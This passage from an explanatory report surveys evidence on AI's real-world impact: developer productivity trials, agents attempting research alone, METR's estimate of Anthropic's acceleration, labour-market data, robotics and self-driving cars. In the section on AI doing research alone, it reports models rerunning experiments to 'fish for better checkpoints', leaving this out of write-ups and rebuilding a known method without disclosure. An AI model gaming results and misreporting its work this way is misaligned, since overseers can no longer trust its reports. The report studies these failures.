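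These tests also leave out teamwork. The Remote Labor Index excludes project management and any other work that one freelancer can't finish alone, and in GDPval and APEX-Agents each task is separate from the rest of the business. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores high on these tests to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as many programmers already do.

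All three tests also end when the agent hands over its work. A freelancer who delivers a faulty drawing may then have to correct it or refund the client, and may lose the next commission. A lawyer can face penalties for bad advice. The Remote Labor Index excludes work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results, so it does not test whether an agent would notice that its plan was failing and change it.

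Physical work is the largest omission from these tests. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Even the apartment redesign depended on physical work. Someone had photographed and measured the bathroom before the freelancer started, and the brief left the contractor to check every dimension on site.

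## Experiments and records from workplaces that use AI

The tests described so far compare an agent working alone with a person working alone. In most workplaces people and agents work together, and AI Engineer's write-up of a 2025 conference talk notes that these tests don't measure how long their joint work takes. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people do their jobs with and without AI, and from the records of firms that have adopted it.

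### Trials with programmers and consultants

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. All regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

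Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, for a total of 246 tasks averaging about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. The researchers measured how long each task took, including any corrections made after another developer reviewed the work. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or code changes, but AI can raise both without getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several.

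The measure was simple:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The programmers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after the trial they believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted just over 60.

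Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result, partly by reviewing 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five. Many of the likely causes were specific to the setting. The programmers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help, and the projects had very high standards for new code. The result was therefore weak evidence about other programmers even at the time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and warned that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them has held up much better, and it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

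METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI helped.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the trial was losing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people who disliked working without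 AI.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because programmers could start one and do something else while it worked. Someone who supervises three agents at once for three hours might record three hours for each task, although each took only one hour of their time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up meaningfully but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), used some assumptions chosen to favour AI and found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and the developers.

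METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, trials with fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more of the people who refuse to work without AI.

A much earlier trial in management consulting gave a more favourable result. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and let some use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. On a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

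GPT-4 is long obsolete, and current models could probably do that last task. But the harm came from consultants trusting a plausible wrong answer, which can happen with any model that makes mistakes. The consultants' tasks were also unfamiliar and self-contained, whereas METR's programmers were working on code they had known for years. Since the weaker model gave the larger benefit, this difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

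### AI doing research alone

AI companies hope that agents will take over whole research projects. In 2026, two groups tested whether agents could do this, and both found that they could do the engineering but could not produce worthwhile research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a new training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

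On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that and excluding ineligible gains. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their own records show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A research manager would have to check everything such an agent reported, which would reduce the benefit of using it.

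Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Both coming up with ideas and carrying them out therefore remain difficult for these models.

Epoch's comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success. Many human projects produce nothing publishable, and Epoch did not measure how often a human team with the same budget would match SDPO. The test also covers only one discovery, so it can't give a general success rate.

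In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

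The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like those of the human authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors found later, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

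The authors who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, so the grading wasn't neutral. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this because ordinary peer review is so erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two papers are a tiny sample, but their faults were so basic that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

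Kirgis and colleagues also cite tests in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. In mathematics, too, models do best on verifiable tasks. Choosing a worthwhile question and recognising that an approach has failed cannot be checked automatically.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI agents that can't run a project may still greatly speed up the people who can. To find out how much, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs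 on donations and accepts no payment for its work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the scores of models from before October 2025 and another to those of later models, including some that Anthropic has not released. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the earlier one.

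METR also guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that researchers did report "signs of life", and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

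Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were to protect information that could help competitors. It also withheld the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

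Anthropic also said in a public document in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Anthropic has reasons to overstate or understate the speedup, since rapid progress attracts investors but also worries regulators.

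Some readers see less acceleration in the same data. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The graph might also show a single jump when Anthropic built the much larger Mythos, rather than a lasting change of pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large, and that Anthropic can't keep making increases of that size.

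A one-time jump could explain the scores of released models, but unreleased models kept improving quickly after the jump, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A jump combined with a faster trend also fits the data well. When dprkay redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos, the later trend was still 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. Some acceleration therefore seems likely on almost any reading, but the public data can't clearly show whether progress became 1.4 times or 2 times as fast.

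Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally provides half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. She gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

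Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. That agrees with Cotra's figure but adds little support, given how badly METR's programmers judged their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and wording. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that staff achieve as much in an hour with AI as they would in four hours without it.

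Anthropic's coding records support a smaller number. The company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for himself, not METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers get at least twice as much done, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. That condition may well fail, because AI often writes more code than necessary.

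Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it AI caused. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, which is separate from the compute that trains the final model. He uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

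If labour and experiment compute both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that to METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. This assumes that Anthropic increased its experiment compute by the same factor as labour. If it did so because AI made the experiments more worthwhile, AI indirectly caused the rest too, but the speed-up would depend on a supply of chips, which can't grow as easily as software.

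### Adoption, revenue and jobs

The effects have been much smaller outside AI companies. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed American workers for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. In August 2025, workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, for 5.7% of their working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Workers estimated that it saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. The researchers calculated that AI might have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. These figures are more than a year old and depend on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

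Use has spread unusually fast in programming. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of the changes that developers recorded on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time they spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. This doesn't prove that the teams were worse off, since bugs may have started from a low level, but it shows why producing more code doesn't necessarily mean finishing more work.

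Revenue from AI has grown much faster than the hours people spend working with it. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

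Effects on employment were hard to find in 2025. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found signs of harm in US payroll records, but only among young workers. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Both findings can be true, because a firm that stops hiring beginners hardly changes the average worker's pay or hours.

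These measures have all grown more slowly than the best test results. METR's time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled and the share of working hours spent using AI rose by about 40% in nine months. The comparison is rough because the units differ. A model with a longer time horizon also has no effect on a firm until the firm buys it, gives it access to the right files and decides which work to hand over.

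### Helping a worker and replacing one

| Evidence | Period | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 2023 (history) | Helped consultants with set tasks | 25% faster where the task suited it |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 (history) | Helped programmers in code they knew well | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR | From August 2025 (history) | Helped a wider group of programmers | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time, probably an underestimate of the gain |
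| Kirgis and colleagues | 2026 | Wrote two research papers alone | Both rejected |
| Owen and Bye | 2026 | Invented a training method alone | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% of the human method's gain; Claude Fable 5: no gain |
| METR | October 2025 to October 2026 | Helped Anthropic's researchers | Progress about 2 times as fast (1.3 to 3) |

These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. METR assessed Anthropic more than a year after its first trial, and AI improved rapidly in between. Anthropic also has unreleased models and staff who know how to use them. The results also cover different kinds of work. An agent that can write and run an experiment saves a researcher days, even if it would have chosen the wrong experiment on its own. Anthropic can therefore speed up a great deal while agents working alone still produce papers that reviewers reject.

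Simple arithmetic shows how large gains on tasks can produce small gains on jobs. If AI can help with a share f of the work and makes that share k times as fast, the worker's total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes half of a job ten times as fast, the worker gets only 1.8 times as much done, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 90% of the job by the same factor, the worker gets 5.3 times as much done. Measured productivity can therefore rise slowly for years and then quickly, as AI takes on the last parts of a job, so the small effects of 2025 are weak evidence about the 2030s.

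The formula also shows that job losses don't depend only on whether AI can do a whole job. At 5.3 times the output per worker, a firm with a fixed amount of work would need only about one in five of its staff, even though AI still couldn't do the job alone. If lower prices brought in 5.3 times as much work, the firm would need all of them.

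## Robots and physical work

The trials and records described so far mostly concern people who work at computers. Nurses, plumbers and cooks also have to move things, which an AI model can do only by controlling a machine. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, but Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still follow a fixed program or a person's remote control. Since 2025, AI models have enabled some robots to handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, though far less reliably than people do.

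### Why physical work lags behind text work

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons. Nobody has kept a comparable record of skilled movement. A video of a cook shows where the hands go but not how hard they press. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read a large language model's training text. That November, the company Generalist AI announced one of the largest collections of robot training data, at 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. The comparison is crude, because an hour of camera footage contains more information than an hour of reading, but a gap of more than 3,000 times still suggests that robots have much less data to learn from.

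Robots also collect new data slowly. A developer can run thousands of programming attempts at once, but a robot makes each attempt in real time, and then someone has to put the objects back. XDOF, a robotics company, can complete 480 test runs a day on six robot workstations, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

Mistakes in physical work can also be harder to undo than a software failure, for example when a robot drops a patient. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded safely in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Safe responses in text therefore don't guarantee safe behaviour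 when a model controls a robot, although the real failure rate would be lower because the researchers designed the situations to expose failures.

Finally, somebody has to build, power and repair every robot. A human hand heals itself and has about 17,000 touch receptors, while many robot hands can't feel anything. The lack of touch may be less of a handicap than it seems. Benjie Holson, who devised a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says the company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, given enough demonstrations.

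### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is called Moravec's paradox. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes it as high-level reasoning needing little computation while basic physical skills need a lot. Moravec argued that sight and movement only seem easy to people because evolution had improved these skills over hundreds of millions of years.

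A recent test fits the paradox well. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

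GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

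Walking is the exception to the paradox. It is a very old skill in evolutionary terms, yet every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Engineers can teach a robot to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, where falls do no damage and a computer can check whether the robot is still upright, so walking is in effect a verifiable task. Language models contribute little to this success, because they generally rely on separate software to control the legs. Anthropic found that its models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

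The paradox therefore still holds for handling soft, fragile or tightly fitting objects, but it no longer holds for movement in general. How easily engineers can simulate and score a skill seems to predict progress better than how long ago it evolved.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures, so it can recognise a watering can before it controls a robot.

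Suppose someone tells the robot to put a watering can on a shelf. Software converts the instruction, the camera images and the current position of each joint into vectors. From these, the network produces a short sequence of actions:

(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = f(images, joint positions, instruction)

Each a is a list of numbers, such as a target angle for every joint, and H is the number of actions in the sequence. At 50 actions a second, a sequence of 50 covers one second of movement. Simpler, faster software turns the targets into motor currents. The robot carries out part or all of the sequence, takes new pictures and repeats the process, so it can correct its grip if the can slips.

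Some early VLAs picked each number from 256 fixed values, so that a language model could output actions as if they were words. If 256 values cover half a turn of a shoulder joint, each step is about 0.7 degrees, which moves a hand 60 centimetres from the joint by about 7 millimetres. That is precise enough to put a block in a bowl but not a key in a lock. Many newer VLAs avoid this problem by generating the whole sequence as continuous numbers, with a method similar to the diffusion used in image generators.

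Training usually begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, often hundreds of times for one task. Software records what the cameras saw and what the operator did. An algorithm then adjusts the robot's neural network to reduce the squared difference between its actions and the operator's. With this method, a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one. Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The company therefore has a person correct the robot and then lets it practise.

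Videos of people are plentiful and can teach a model what a task looks like, but they contain no motor commands. Simulation provides motor commands and unlimited attempts. Developers vary the simulated friction, weight and lighting so the network can cope with differences from reality. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a humanoid control network that worked on real robots without further training. Cloth, liquids and tight fits are harder to simulate accurately, which helps explain why robots have trouble with them.

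For longer jobs, many humanoids use two models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that one plans the steps and the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA), carries them out. Google's planner handles tasks that last several minutes. A general-purpose model such as Astra can also control a robot by writing code or choosing where the hand should go, while other software works out the joint angles. *Robot-Use Agents* reports that such models leave long pauses between commands because their reasoning is slow and they usually run over the internet.

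### From videos to paid work

Videos of robots are weak evidence, because viewers rarely see the failed attempts. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee posted a video of GPT-6 Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) notes that this took five iterations. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) reports a test that is more informative because it includes the failures. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

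XDOF's Ember-0 test has real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 19.6% success rate, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into an index and compares the best system at each date with π0, a VLA that led the index in October 2024. The best system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Most of the recent jump came from two language models released eight days apart, while dedicated robot models stayed on the slower trend, so it is too early to treat five weeks as the new pace.

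The best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. A single attempt takes roughly 3 minutes and $12, so most of the cost comes from failures. If the success rate rose to 90%, a completed task would cost about $13 at the same cost per attempt.

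Google DeepMind's results also vary widely between tasks. A humanoid using Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task with a ziplock bag. On November 10 the company introduced a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls its most capable vision-language-action model. Google says success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the task, but even a doubling would raise the success rate for installing a light bulb to only 72%.

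The new model did much better on a narrow job in real factories. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate. The project is still a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google has not published the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If a robot placed one bracket every 30 seconds, a 96% success rate would mean a failure about every 12 minutes, so somebody would have to stay nearby.

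| Test | Setting | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated rooms | 10 household and light industrial tasks | 61% |
| XDOF, GPT-6.2 Astra | Real robots | 16 handling tasks | 41.2% |
| Playground, best language model | Real robots | The hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC | About 10% |
| Gasgoo, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Working car plants | Sorting metal brackets | 96% |

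Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data, on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. The company had collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 other homes. The model performed better as the number of training homes grew, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. The robot still failed at some chores, but the result suggests that robots may not need training in every new home.

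Commercial use of robots is growing, but mostly for simple, repetitive jobs. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, most of them specialised machines for moving or sorting goods. Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. The work took well over a year, which implies only a few hundred crates a day.

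### Self-driving cars

People have been trying to automate driving for longer than any other skilled physical work in public places. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Tesla's Elon Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the desert race.

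The service has since grown quickly. By December 2025, Waymo provided about 450,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Uber averaged nearly 40 million trips a day worldwide, so Waymo's share of the taxi business was still tiny.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. These are Waymo's own figures, but an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

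Deaths are too rare to measure at this scale. American drivers cause about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to go about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower, and further if there were one. The rarest failures of a new surgical or nursing robot would likewise take the longest to measure.

Driverless cars also have limits that crash rates don't capture. Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared for, and its cars can get guidance from remote staff. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of its cars stopped and blocked the road. A single crash can also end a business. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian already hit by another vehicle. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service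 a year later.

Self-driving cars took fifteen years to get from a race to public service, but that is a poor guide to how long other robots will take. A laundry robot that drops a sock hurts nobody, so it could go on sale at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a car. Today's models are also far better than anything available in 2012. On the other hand, a household robot's job is harder in one respect, because it has to handle objects all day while a car mostly has to avoid touching them.

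### How long it would take to build enough robots

Even a perfect robot would have to be manufactured in huge numbers. Analysts' estimates of humanoid production in 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,000, and many of those robots went to laboratories, schools and shows. Suppose that output was 15,000 in 2025 and doubles every year. The total built by the end of a year n years later is

15,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1)

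About 3.5 billion people work worldwide. If half of them do mainly physical work, and one robot does as much as one person, it would take 175 million robots to do 10% of physical labour.

| Growth in yearly output | Robots built by the end of 2030 | Year the total passes 175 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 million | 2046 |
| 100% (doubling) | 0.9 million | 2038 |
| 200% (tripling) | 5.5 million | 2034 |

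The date depends much more on the growth rate than on how much work each robot does. With output doubling every year, the date moves from 2038 to 2036 if each robot does the work of three people by running day and night, or to 2039 if each does half the work of one person. Wear also matters little at that growth rate. If robots lasted only five years, the number in working order would be about 3% lower.

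Doubling until 2038 would mean making about 123 million humanoids that year, compared with roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year today. At $16,000 each, the launch price of a basic Unitree G1, they would cost about $2 trillion. Fast growth isn't guaranteed. Annual sales of ordinary industrial robots were about 542,000 in 2024, barely changed since 2021. But specialised machines could do part of the work, so counting only humanoids may make the date too late.

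On these numbers, robots could not do a significant share of the world's physical work by 2030, however fast AI improves. They could by the end of the 2030s, but only if robot production at least doubles nearly every year and the robots are good enough to be worth buying.

### Disagreement about dates

Roboticists disagree about whether the robots will be good enough. In 2025, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of about five years until a robot could run a household by itself. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted in January 2026 that robots would still be far less dexterous than human hands after 2036. Both have commercial interests in robotics, since Levine has a company to promote and Brooks's firm builds simpler machines than humanoids.

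Such predictions have a poor record, which supports the sceptics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. But they think the evidence is stronger now. Holson, the author of the household challenges, says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

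Brooks also doubted that language models would help. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." That is hard to reconcile with Playground's current ranking, which places two language models above every dedicated robot model. Brooks may still be right about fine touch, which those models handle badly.

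If AI keeps improving, it could also speed up robotics research. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, carry out tasks with a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed. Google already uses Gemini 4 Argon to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse why robots fail.

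Robots at work could also fill the gap in training data. If 100,000 robots ran around the clock, they would record 100,000 years of experience in a year, which equals Goldberg's estimate for text. With yearly doubling, manufacturers would have built that many by the end of 2027. But firms will deploy that many robots only if the robots are already useful, and much of the data would show the same few movements.

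AI can do much less to shorten physical processes. A year-long durability test still takes a year, and a new factory needs land, machinery and a supply of motors and batteries. Better AI is therefore likely to speed up the development of a robot that can do a plumber's job more than it speeds up the manufacture of enough robots to replace plumbers.

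## Computing power, data, energy and money behind the progress

Developers have improved AI models largely by using more chips, electricity and data every year. Forecasts that extend the trends in test scores or time horizons into the 2030s assume that this growth will continue or that something will replace it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to the model's size and the amount of training data. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e^loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

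The two founding papers are now history. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and training compute grew. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making models too big for the data they used, and fitted this formula:

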